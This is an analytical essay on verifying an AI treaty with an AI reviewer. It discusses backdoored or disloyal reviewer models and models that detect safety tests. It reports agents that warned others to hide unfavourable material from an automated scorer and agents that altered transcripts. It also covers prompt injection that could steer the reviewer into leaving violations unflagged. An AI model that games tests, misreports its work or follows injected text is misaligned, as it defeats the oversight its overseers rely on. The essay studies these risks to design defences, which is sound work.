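Releasing a model's weights lets each side run the model on its own computers and test it as often as it likes, without asking the builder. It also rules out the simplest tricks, such as a remote company quietly changing the model on the day of the inspection. But the weights are a very long list of numbers, and nobody can find a hidden loyalty by reading them the way a programmer might find a suspicious line of code.

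Taylor's auditors had the weights of all five models and still did badly. In the AuditBench experiment, tools that examined a model's internal workings were less useful than the best tools for questioning it, partly because the auditing agent didn't know how to interpret the results. Better tools may change this, but a government choosing an AI reviewer now could learn less from the model's weights than it might expect.

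Inspectors could often learn more from the training data. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of their training data, and it could pick out many of the examples that created the loyalty. It did so less reliably as they mixed in more harmless material. But companies that publish weights often keep the data secret. Even if a company published a dataset, inspectors would need evidence that it had trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

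Unlimited testing is also less useful if the model can detect that it is being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a Neo Research evaluation of how often models recognised an invented scenario and adjusted their answers. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. A disloyal reviewer with this ability could achieve excellent measured recall by flagging every planted test record it recognised, while ignoring the real violations. Even staged violations would help only if the model couldn't tell them from real ones, which inspectors would struggle to show.

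An older model is less likely to contain a backdoor aimed at the treaty. A company that released a model two years before the negotiations began could hardly have prepared it for the inspections, though it might have trained the model to favor the company's home country in general. Inspectors who chose such a model would be accepting a less capable tool in exchange for a somewhat lower risk that it was built to mislead them.

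### National slant in existing models

There is good evidence that a model's origin affects its answers about politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models, but the rates were low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers to one set of questions, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

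CAISI later found the same difference between languages with a larger set of questions. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, describes a 2026 study in which Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of 145 politically sensitive questions, while Western models refused at most 3%.

Much of this is presumably deliberate censorship by the companies. But American models can also pick up a slant that their builders didn't intend. Fortune (2026) reports on a paper in *Nature* that tested several Claude and GPT models for distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media. The models could reproduce between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included this material.

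The CAISI figures come from one of the two rivals, and American officials chose the questions and decided which narratives were misleading. China has its own evaluators. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes safety tests that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, ran on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. CAICT rated nine of them medium risk. If a Chinese institute tested American models for slant, it would probably start from a different list of misleading claims and could well reach the opposite conclusion about which country's models are neutral.

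None of these evaluations asked a model to review a lab's records. A model that repeats the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang may still notice that a training run has no approval number. Political slant might matter more when a staff message mentions a ministry or a military customer, because a model that refuses to discuss the subject could leave the record unflagged. The gap between languages is the more useful warning, because staff at a Chinese lab would write most of their messages in Chinese. Inspectors who measured a model's recall only on English records could badly overestimate its recall on Chinese ones.

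Further training can remove at least some slant. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model that had learned from the first said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to adapt an open model for inspections, but political censorship is easy to test for because the questions to ask are well known.

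### Using one model from each side

Each side could instead supply a model, and people could examine every record that either of them flagged. Neither builder would then have to trust the other's work. Suppose that there are 200 relevant records and each model misses 20% of them. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

But some records are hard for any model. If the second model misses 60% of the records that the first missed, the share becomes

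0.20 × 0.60 = 12%

The pair would still be better than either model alone, but it would miss three times as many records as the simple calculation suggests.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant records that each model finds | 160 | 160 |
| Records that both models find | 128 | 144 |
| Records that at least one model finds | 192 | 176 |
| Records that both miss | 8 | 24 |
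| Total that inspectors would estimate from the overlap | 200 | 178 |

The last row shows how shared errors can also mislead inspectors about how many records they missed. If the models err independently, the second model finds the same proportion of the records the first model found as it does of all relevant records. Inspectors could then estimate the total as 160 × 160 / 128 = 200 and correctly conclude that they had missed eight. With shared errors, the same method gives 160 × 160 / 144, or about 178, so they would think they had missed two records when they had missed 24.

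Research on existing models suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This differs from the 60% in the calculation, which is how often the second model fails where the first has failed. The paper also found that the more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Choosing the two best models could therefore mean choosing two that make many of the same errors.

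American and Chinese models may be more alike than they seem. In September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, according to The Korea Times. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which could pass on mistakes as well as skills. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. Both accusations are American, but if they are even partly right, a Chinese model would be a less independent check on an American one than either government might hope.

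Models also seem to judge similar models more leniently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. If the lab's agents and both reviewers were trained on similar data, all three might find the same bad excuse convincing.

Inspectors could use planted test records to measure how often the second model misses what the first model missed, but they would need many of them. With 60 planted records, the first model would miss about 12. If the second missed seven of those 12, the 95% interval for this shared error rate would run from about 28% to 85%. With 300 planted records, if the first model missed 60 and the second missed 36 of those, the interval would run from about 46% to 72%.

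A pair of models is most useful when one is deliberately disloyal. If the lab's model ignored every real violation, the inspecting party's model would still find 80% of them, because the lab's model can't cancel a flag. This protection would disappear if both models had to flag a record before anyone looked at it. Two honest models with independent errors would then find only 64% of the relevant records, and one disloyal model could reduce that to zero. The inspected party might prefer this rule because it would expose fewer innocent records. It would be better to let either model flag a record but limit how many each may flag, so that the inspecting party's model couldn't expose every record to its government.

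The second reviewer doesn't have to be as good as the first. A model that missed 30% of relevant records, but whose errors were independent of the first model's, would reduce the share that both miss to 6%, half the figure for the more accurate pair with shared errors. This is a reason to consider using something other than another large language model as the second reviewer. The older software that Cormack and Grossman tested on the opioid documents would have neither a language model's political slant nor its leniency towards other agents, though at a first inspection it might have only planted violations to learn from.

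## How could rival states agree on a review tool?

Even if the review uses one model from each side, the two governments still have to agree on the versions, the instructions and the computers. Each also needs some assurance that the other has changed nothing since they agreed. Arms control inspectors have faced the same problem for decades when they wanted to bring an instrument into a rival's military base.

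### How inspectors get an instrument through the gate

Suppose inspectors bring a radiation detector to a missile base. They worry that the host could alter it to read low. The host worries that it contains a hidden recorder, or that it measures enough to give away the design of a warhead. Authentication is the inspecting party's check that an instrument gives true readings. Certification is the inspected party's check that the instrument is safe to admit and reveals no more than the two sides agreed. The two checks conflict. To certify the detector properly, the host's engineers would want to open it, preferably in their own laboratory and for several weeks. After that, the inspectors could no longer be sure what was inside.

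The Chemical Weapons Convention settles most of this argument in advance. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the treaty's international staff, the Technical Secretariat, draw up a list of equipment, and the member states approve it together. The secretariat keeps the equipment in its own custody, calibrates it and protects it against alteration. At the point of entry, the inspected state may examine each item in front of the inspectors. It can exclude an item that doesn't match the description on the list or lacks the secretariat's authenticating documents and devices. Otherwise it has to let the item in, and the examination does not extend the inspection's deadlines.

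The convention has a similar rule for inspectors. A state may object to a particular inspector at any time, and the objection takes effect 30 days after the secretariat receives it. But once the state has been notified of an inspection, it cannot have anyone removed from that inspection team. An AI treaty could copy this rule for model versions, so that a government could reject a version months before an inspection but not after being notified of it.

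Under the chemical treaty, inspectors may also ask to use the site's own equipment when theirs is not enough, and the state must comply as far as it can. The AI Frontiers suggestion that inspectors direct a company's own AI agents would count as using site equipment.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on an inspection tool that took one narrow measurement. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the treaty's negotiators had to distinguish very similar missiles, only some of which the treaty covered. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, which carried one. American inspectors could hold a neutron detector outside a closed missile canister and see whether the readings fitted one warhead or three. A neutron count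 reveals little about how a warhead is built, which is presumably why the Soviet side could accept it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, often shares cameras and measuring instruments with other authorities, such as the European Union's nuclear inspectors. Sharing is cheaper and spares the plant a second set of instruments. But the agency has to reach its own conclusions, so it needs data that the other user could not have changed. For example, the sensor can add a cryptographic signature to each reading before anybody receives it.

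Specialists in warhead verification have also found a way to keep authentication and certification from undermining each other. The inspecting party supplies two identical detectors, and the parties randomly choose one to use and one to take apart. If somebody has altered both, dismantling one should expose it. If somebody has altered only one, they have a 50% chance of dismantling that one. If they start with ten detectors and dismantle nine, the chance of dismantling a single altered one rises to 90%.

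### The same steps for a review tool

| For an instrument | For a review tool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A place on the approved list | One frozen version of the AI reviewer and its software | The version soon falls behind the agents it has to follow |
| A description of what it measures | Agreed instructions and a limit on what it may report | A lab that knows the instructions can prepare for them |
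| Calibration | A jointly written test set | A good score covers only cases like those in the test |
| A repeated measurement | A second run with the same result | Small differences in software can change the answer |
| Seals and custody | Joint control of the computers | Nobody can fully check an advanced chip |
| Replacement | A rule for updates | Either side could block a better version |

Freezing the tool's version is the easiest step. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. If both governments compute the hash of the model's weights and software when they approve them, either can compute it again on the day of the inspection to check that nothing has changed. Inspectors have no equally good way to compare two detectors, which may look identical but differ inside.

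Drawing lots between two copies of one model, to decide which to use and which to take apart, would be pointless. Any backdoor would be in both copies, and auditors can miss a backdoor even when they have the model's weights. Inspectors could get some of the benefit of random selection by approving several models from different builders and drawing one on the day of the inspection. A lab that had corrupted one of five models would then have a 20% chance of being reviewed by that model. However, each additional model would take months to examine, and the weakest of the five would be used a fifth of the time.

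The inspected party would want to read the AI reviewer's instructions in full to make sure they did not include a request for the lab's most promising research ideas. It would also want a limit on the output. For each flagged record, the reviewer might report only the record's number, the rule it appears to break and at most five lines of text. But *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives a good reason to keep some of the test material secret. A party that knows exactly what it will face can produce work that passes the tests and still defeats their purpose. The parties could therefore share the instructions but keep the planted test records sealed.

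Each government could write half of the test set and give the other only a hash of its half. On the day of the test, they would reveal both halves and use the hashes to check that neither had changed its half after seeing how the model behaved. They would probably disagree about some of the answers, such as whether a case like run 32 was a violation. It is much better to have that argument over an invented record than over a real one after somebody has made an accusation.

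A flag is also easier to defend if anyone can reproduce it. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same record might be flagged in one run and not in the next. Engineers can switch off this randomness, but small differences may remain because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how the software groups its work. The parties would therefore have to freeze the software and the type of chip as well as the model. Either side could then rerun a random sample of the records to check that nobody had altered the results.

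Controlling the computers is harder. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to examine the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. A state that takes dozens of chips apart therefore can't be sure that the ones it leaves in place are unaltered. Random checks would still make it difficult to alter many chips secretly, but they would be little use if one altered chip were enough to compromise the review. Harack and colleagues suggest surrounding the advanced chips with simpler hardware that both sides can inspect, and monitoring the whole installation with cameras and other sensors.

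The rule for updates has to deal with a government that prefers a weak old version of the tool and refuses to approve a new one. The rule might keep the old version in service until both sides approve a replacement, and give inspectors more time on site for each month that the replacement is overdue. If approval of the old version instead expired after a year, that government could leave the inspectors with no tool by refusing to approve a new one. Before approving a new version, the parties could run it on the sealed tests and on some records from the previous inspection, then look at every record on which the two versions disagreed.

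### What a detector has that a language model lacks

A neutron detector measures one quantity over a known range. If it reads correctly beside a weak source and a strong one, engineers have good physical reasons to expect correct readings in between. The cases in a test of a language model don't lie on a single scale like this. A model may flag an agent that starts a run without approval and another that forges an approval, yet miss run 32, in which the approval is genuine but the purpose has changed.

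An early experiment shows how uneven these abilities can be. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Gemini 1.5 Flash had to check whether any neighbouring points had the same colour in a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points. When the model approved a colouring it was right 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. It more often wrote a correct program for the same check. Anyone who had tested only its programming would have badly overestimated its ability to check a colouring by itself. That model is now long out of date, and current ones would do far better.

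This is a reason to give the AI reviewer as little of the inspection work as possible. A short ordinary program can match approval numbers to training runs, and engineers from both countries can read it line by line. The AI reviewer would then handle the messages and transcripts, which such a program can't review.

An AI reviewer is also harder to certify than the INF detector was. The detector gave inspectors a few neutron readings, and the Soviet side could work out in advance everything they might reveal. A language model writes text, which could repeat or paraphrase anything in the records it has read. It will also see the lab's name on almost every page and could treat some labs differently, whereas a detector works the same way whoever owns the missile.

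### Who chooses the tool in a lawsuit

American courts have considered whether one side in a lawsuit may dictate how the other searches its own documents. Two of the best-known rulings came from Andrew Peck, a New York magistrate judge and early supporter of technology-assisted review.

In Rio Tinto v. Vale (2015), a dispute between mining companies over iron ore in Guinea, Peck approved a protocol for the software that the parties had negotiated. He did not decide whether a party must show its opponent the documents it uses to train the software. He noted that the opponent could check the work in other ways, such as estimating recall at the end and looking for gaps in what it received. Later that year he appointed Maura Grossman, who had co-written the 2011 comparison of software with human reviewers, to handle disputes about the process.

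In Hyles v. New York City (2016), a woman suing the city for discrimination wanted it to use technology-assisted review, while the city preferred keyword searches. Judge Peck thought her method was generally better but refused to impose it, because the party that holds the documents is normally best placed to decide how to search them.

If a treaty followed Hyles, the inspected party would choose the tool and the inspecting party could complain only about the results. Treaty inspectors would have no judge to order a second search, so they would do better with the chemical weapons rule, under which they bring the equipment and the host checks it. Rio Tinto is a more useful precedent than Hyles, because the parties negotiated a protocol before the search and a neutral expert dealt with disputes during it. Two rival states might struggle to agree on such an expert, but they could agree on a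 small panel and let each side strike out some of the names.

### Building a tool that neither side controls

Several researchers have proposed a system that both sides trust to read secret material and report only a conclusion. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could jointly design an "Evaluations Bot" to test each other's AI models. Taking part in the design could make each country more confident that the bot had no backdoor for leaking its secrets. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that AI systems that develop new algorithms keep logs for a trusted verifier to read, which is similar to reading agent transcripts. In November 2024, they estimated that AI systems for such confidential work might take one to four years to develop. They also warned that a model capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy enough to do it.

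In another of Scher and Thiergart's designs, one country would write a small classifier and the other would run it on the requests people make to its models. The classifier could report only "permitted" or "not permitted", and an isolated multinational committee might examine whatever it rejected. Scher and Thiergart think the classifier could be useful even if it missed many violating requests, because a serious violation would involve many of them and catching one would be enough. Their argument probably holds if the misses are scattered, but it would fail if every request used the same unfamiliar wording, because the classifier could then miss them all.

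Shumailov and colleagues say that before two parties could use a model as a go-between, they would have to agree on the model, its exact instructions, and what may go in and come out. The model must also keep no memory between uses. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unprotected. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only YES or NO. If the answer is YES, both parties find out.

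A single answer of this kind would not work for a lab's whole collection of records. Suppose that an AI reviewer wrongly flags only one innocent record in a million, which is enormously better than either program managed on the opioid documents. In a collection of a million innocent records, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 = about 63%

Most honest labs would get a YES. Inspectors would then need to see which records caused it, so the records would no longer all stay secret. A bare YES or NO suits a narrow question about one record better, such as whether a given ticket approves a particular run.

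Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already vetted the model and found it free of backdoors, so their scheme leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. They also acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematics. But cryptography alone is far too slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that running a language model entirely under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token. Even at 100 seconds per token, a transcript of three million tokens would take about nine and a half years.

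Duddu and He have built a working version of the go-between. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the rest of the computer cannot read or change. To show that the right program is running, the chip computes a hash of the program, combines it with a random number that the other party has just sent, and signs the result with a secret key held in the hardware. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. In an inspection, each government could use this check to confirm that the agreed model was running, even if the computer was in the other's building.

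One research team found that a protected chip was not enough to keep data secret, because a model can still reveal secrets in its answers. They trained their model to resist requests for sensitive text and added a second program that rewrites answers containing too much of it. They report negligible leakage and a drop in performance of less than six percentage points on other tasks. When someone searches a database, the model reads every record, so the computer's owner can't tell which ones mattered. Inspectors would find this useful, since a lab that saw which transcripts they were reading could guess what they suspected. The rewriting might suit them less, because the data's owner decides what counts as sensitive, and a lab could include details that would prove a violation.

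The design also requires everyone to trust the chip's maker, and the examples given, Intel and Nvidia, are both American. A Chinese government that suspected an American model of spying would be unlikely to trust a signature from an American chip. Duddu and He also leave out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its timing or power use, and a state with the computer in its own building would be well placed to attempt them.

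Harack and colleagues would therefore put the hardware in a neutral data centre, perhaps in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both parties would inspect and monitor the building, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Automated checks would run first. If they raised a concern, human assessors could look at selected material and report one bit for each judgment, possibly with a flag visible from outside the site. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms, which is some precedent for showing secrets under such conditions.

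Assessors would still remember what they had seen after an inspection ended. Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for any state or major AI company for some years, or having them live at an isolated site, though they admit that isolation looks unworkable in most cases. Each party might also keep the right to erase everything in the building if it feared an attack. A cheating government could use that right just before the assessors found evidence against it, so a treaty would need to treat an unexplained erasure as a violation.

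Harack and colleagues believe construction could start immediately, but say such a site would face security problems that have no publicly known robust solution. They call its feasibility a major crux for the future of AI verification. Reviewing lab records there would also mean sending copies of staff messages and agent transcripts abroad, which a government might resist even if it trusted the site.

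### The proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention

One government has publicly proposed an AI system for checking compliance with a treaty. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that details of the plan were sparse.

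The convention has no inspectors and no agreed way to verify compliance, and the last major attempt to create one failed in 2001. An AI system can't give it inspection powers that its members haven't granted. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a more modest, voluntary one-year trial in which software would compare the reports that members exchange each year and look for gaps or inconsistencies. Even this trial would be short of data, because 74 of the 113 states that submitted reports kept theirs restricted. A tool limited to public reports could check only the other 39, and would be most likely to flag the countries that had disclosed the most.

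According to the article, governments are likely to object to any system that appears to be controlled by the United States or a single company. The article recommends that a flag lead to a notice with reasons, then a period for a written reply, and only then formal consultations. An AI treaty could use the same order, so that the lab could produce the engineer's approval for run 32 and explain how it understood that approval before any government called the run a violation.

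Little had come of the proposal by the end of 2025. A working group on strengthening the convention met for the seventh time that December, but it had produced only draft reports, which recommended a new working group on compliance and verification. That group could try out an AI system. The convention's members had four meetings scheduled for 2026.

### What the tool could give away

Even a tool that both sides trusted to find violations might reveal too much. An article in War on the Rocks argues that better analysis can both help and hurt arms control, because the same system that detects a forbidden training run can also infer secrets from harmless data. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a lab runs large experiments, and chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, such details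 could show when a new model is due. The inspected party also has to consider what a rival might learn from the same data in five years, with a much better model.

Limiting the tool to yes-or-no answers helps less than it seems to if inspectors can choose the questions as they go. Suppose a lab wants to hide how many chips it has, and the number is between 1 and 131,072. An inspector could ask whether it is above 65,536, halve the remaining range with each further question, and know the exact number after 17 answers. An agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance, or at least limit how many the inspectors may ask.

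No calculation can determine the right limit. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not seismology. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

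Harack gives the most hopeful answer, which is that both sides could examine all of the tool's code before it runs. Engineers can also write the software to keep and send nothing beyond the agreed result, whereas a human inspector remembers what he has seen. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated this approach with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The parties inspected the code, which then ran on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks current hardware is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets. He would not rely on it against the United States or China, because it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

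The argument about software also applies better to the program around an AI reviewer than to the reviewer. Engineers can read the program and confirm that it sends out only a record number and five lines of text. But the model chooses those lines, and a dishonest model could pick ones that describe a valuable new training method, though each choice might look like a reasonable flag.

War on the Rocks proposes "filterability" as a design requirement, meaning that the information that shows compliance should be separate from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible for large computing centres against a hostile state. It is probably harder still for transcripts and staff messages, because a message that permits an agent to follow up an interesting result may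 well describe the result in the same sentence. An inspector who saw only the permission could not judge what it covered.

Deleting the records after each inspection would protect them from being analyzed later with better models, but the inspecting party would then have trouble defending an accusation. The parties could leave a sealed copy at the lab, encrypted so that opening it required a key from each government, and destroy it after an agreed period. The inspected party could still refuse to use its key, so the treaty would have to specify what the other side may conclude from a refusal.

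## What if the records are prepared to mislead the tool?

To approve a review tool, the inspected party's engineers have to examine it closely, and a lab that meant to cheat could use what they learned. With its own copy of the AI reviewer, the lab could run it on its records before the inspectors arrived, see which ones it flagged, and change or remove them. Suppose the tool normally finds 80% of violating records, and each new draft of a record has an independent 20% chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one of ten drafts gets past is

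1 − 0.8^10 = about 89%

Drafts of the same record would be similar, so the real figure is probably lower, but the lab could write many more than ten. The inspectors would still believe that their tool had a recall of 80%, because they had measured it on records that nobody had prepared to mislead it.

Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have tried to design ciphers that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key. An AI reviewer has no key, so it is safer if the lab knows less about it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its guide to attacks on AI systems that developers may make attacks harder by releasing less information about a model and limiting how many queries each user can send. But if the tool is kept secret from a government, that government can't certify it.

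One compromise is to let the inspected party test the tool a fixed number of times in a shared room, without keeping a copy. This wouldn't work for an openly released model, which the lab could test privately. Another is to choose some details of the inspection at random after the lab can no longer change its records. The lab could give the inspecting party a hash of each day's records, so that any later change would show. Months later, the two sides would randomly select one of several approved models and the training runs to examine. A lab that wanted to mislead the tool would have to prepare every record on the day it was written, for every model that might be selected. That is much harder than rewriting a few records the week before an inspection, though a lab could automate it.

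### Records left out

In 2005, the chip designer Qualcomm sued its rival Broadcom over two video-compression patents. Broadcom replied that Qualcomm had taken part in the group that wrote an industry video standard, and so couldn't enforce the patents against products that followed the standard. Qualcomm denied taking part until one of its own witnesses admitted, near the end of the trial, that she had received the group's emails. Qualcomm had given Broadcom 1.2 million pages of marginally relevant documents, but it then found more than 46,000 relevant documents that it had never handed over. In 2008 a judge ordered Qualcomm to pay about $8.5 million towards Broadcom's legal costs, and the courts refused to let it enforce the patents against products that used the standard.

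Even a tool with perfect recall on the 1.2 million pages could not have found the missing documents, which Broadcom discovered by questioning a person.

A European competition case came closer to what treaty inspectors would fear, because a company hid a research project. When Merck bought the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich in 2015, the European Commission required the sale of part of the business to preserve competition. Sigma-Aldrich gave the Commission misleading information about a closely linked research project that it would otherwise have had to include in the sale. The Commission fined it €7.5 million in 2021.

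Records can also disappear because nobody saves them. In Epic Games' lawsuit against Google, a judge found that Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours when it had a duty to keep them. In 2023, he told the jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found for Epic. An AI treaty could allow the same assumption, but it would first need to specify which records a lab must keep and for how long. Otherwise, a lab could reply that it deletes everyone's messages after a day to save space.

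### Records buried in bulk

A party can also hand over everything and leave its opponent to find the important part. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did this in a fraud case against David Stockman, who had run the car-parts maker Collins & Aikman. When he asked for the documents that supported its accusations, it gave him 1.7 million documents totaling 10.6 million pages. One person would need more than a century of full-time work to read them. In 2009, Judge Shira Scheindlin ordered the agency to give him the folders in which its staff had sorted the evidence by accusation.

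The retailer Sears tried a different argument in the 1970s, after a child's pyjamas caught fire. It said it couldn't find similar complaints because it filed claims alphabetically by the customer's name. The judge held that a company with a huge number of records could not escape its duties by filing them badly. Treaty inspectors could use both rulings. A lab would have to hand over any index or summary its own staff used, and it could not blame a confusing filing system for its failure to find an approval.

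Some of the bulk in an AI lab's records would be innocent, so inspectors would have trouble proving that the lab had made them bulky on purpose. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warn that AI agents produce very large logs, which are often repetitive, loosely structured and full of material that doesn't help anyone oversee the agents.

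Bulk also gives people more false flags to check. Suppose the AI reviewer flags one in a thousand innocent records. With a million records, people would have to reject about 1,000 false flags. If the lab handed over 100 million, they would have to reject about 100,000, which would take one person more than nine working years at ten minutes each. A limit on the number of flags would make the problem worse, because false flags could use up most of the allowance.

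Padding weakens random samples too. If one record in 1,000 shows a violation and the lab adds 99 innocent records for every existing one, the rate falls to one in 100,000. A sample of 3,000 records then has a 3% chance of including a violation, instead of 95%. Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by weighting the sample by computing power, so that a job using twice as many chip-hours is twice as likely to be chosen. A lab can produce a million pointless transcripts with little computing power, but pointless training runs would use up chips it wants for research.

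### Records worded to look innocent

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He also found that the company had trained its employees not to create damaging evidence, partly by telling them to avoid terms such as "market share". Google still lost because the case also rested on its contracts, its payments and its actual share of searches. Careful wording could not disguise the size of the $26.3 billion it paid other companies in 2021 to make its search engine the default.

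A lab could train its staff in the same way, so that nobody ever wrote that an agent had chosen an experiment. Each message might be true, and an inspector who read only that message would have no reason to be suspicious. This is harder to catch than a forged approval because there is no false statement to find. As in the Google case, inspectors would need other evidence, such as when an agent submitted a job and when a person first opened the plan for it.

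AI agents write many of a lab's records, including descriptions of code changes and summaries of experiments. They may make their work look better than it was, even if nobody at the lab wants them to, and they may expect a machine to read what they write. Some of the agents at OpenAI, which expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, warned newcomers not to look at material that would count against them. In small tests, agents altered about 7% of the transcripts that METR reviewed.

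An honest lab could therefore hand over misleading records without knowing it. The six agencies recommend that companies isolate agents to keep them from writing to the logs. This would protect a scheduler log or a power reading, but it can't fully protect a transcript, because the agent writes much of it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also describe an invented company in which an intruder misuses a trusted purchasing agent. The logs look legitimate because the agent has permission to change contracts and approve payments. Even an accurate log may show only that an authorized account gave the order, and not that an intruder was behind it.

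### Text that steers the AI reviewer

A record can contain text that the AI reviewer treats as an instruction. This is known as prompt injection, and human inspectors are not vulnerable to it. If an approval ticket contained such text, the model might not flag the ticket, or might describe it in a way that hides the problem. The lab's managers, a single employee or an AI agent could have added the text.

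*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this is so difficult to fix. It compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text could never be run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the inspectors' instructions and the lab's records as one series of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them.

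Developers can mark which text is data, train a model to prioritize its original instructions, or filter for suspicious passages. David C thinks these measures are worth taking, but he warns against relying on a list of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always find another wording. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers eliminated the database attack. He advises designers to reduce both the chance of an attack and the harm it can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a task if the remaining risk is too great.

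Other official guidance takes a similar view:

| Guidance | What it holds about prevention |
|---|---|
| NIST, March 2025 | Existing measures do not fully protect against every technique, so designers may want to assume that attacks will happen |
| NCSC, December 2025 | Complete prevention may never be possible |
| Six agencies, May 2026 | Checking and filtering what an agent reads can partly reduce the risk |
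| NCSC, August 2026 | Organisations should limit the damage with isolation, human oversight and tightly controlled access |

The NCSC published its temporary August advice after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, and it was still working on formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A treaty negotiated now should assume that some attacks will succeed, although none of this proves that prevention is impossible.

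A public competition supports that assumption. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to take control of agents running on 13 leading models by placing text in the material the agents were reading. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attempt succeeded against each model. Failure rates differed sharply, and the most capable models were not always the most resistant. Inspectors would therefore have to test resistance separately from recall. The result would also overstate the tool's resistance, since a state could spend far more time and money on one model than the contestants did.

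Finding a prompt injection in a lab's records would not always prove that the lab had cheated. AI labs study prompt injection, so their records probably contain thousands of examples from their own security tests. An agent that browses the web may also copy an injection into its transcript by accident. A treaty could reasonably ban text addressed to the AI reviewer in approval tickets and job descriptions, where it has no honest use, and require labs to list the projects that study prompt injection.

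### What the defences can do

The most common official advice is to give the model as little power as possible. David C relays the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Under that rule, the AI reviewer in an inspection would have no access to other labs' records, the list of planted test records or the internet. Steering text could not then make it leak those records or that list, or damage the lab's systems.

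This defence has a serious gap, because an AI reviewer with no special powers can still do harm by leaving a record unflagged. NIST notes that researchers have used prompt injection to make models write false summaries and hide particular sources, and either would be enough to spoil an inspection.

Inspectors could reduce this risk by running a fresh copy of the model on each record, so that text in one record could affect only the answer about that record. Each copy would have to fill in the same few fields, such as the approval number and the name of the person who approved the run, and an ordinary program could check those fields against the ticket system. But a model that reads records separately would miss a case like run 32, which requires comparing the ticket with the transcript. A second model could make that comparison from the completed fields, without seeing the original text.

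The six agencies also recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Reading a rival state's research records is sensitive and not low-risk. An AI reviewer that only fills in fields is much less dangerous than the agents the agencies mainly had in mind, but a government that followed this advice strictly would not let an agent browse the records freely.

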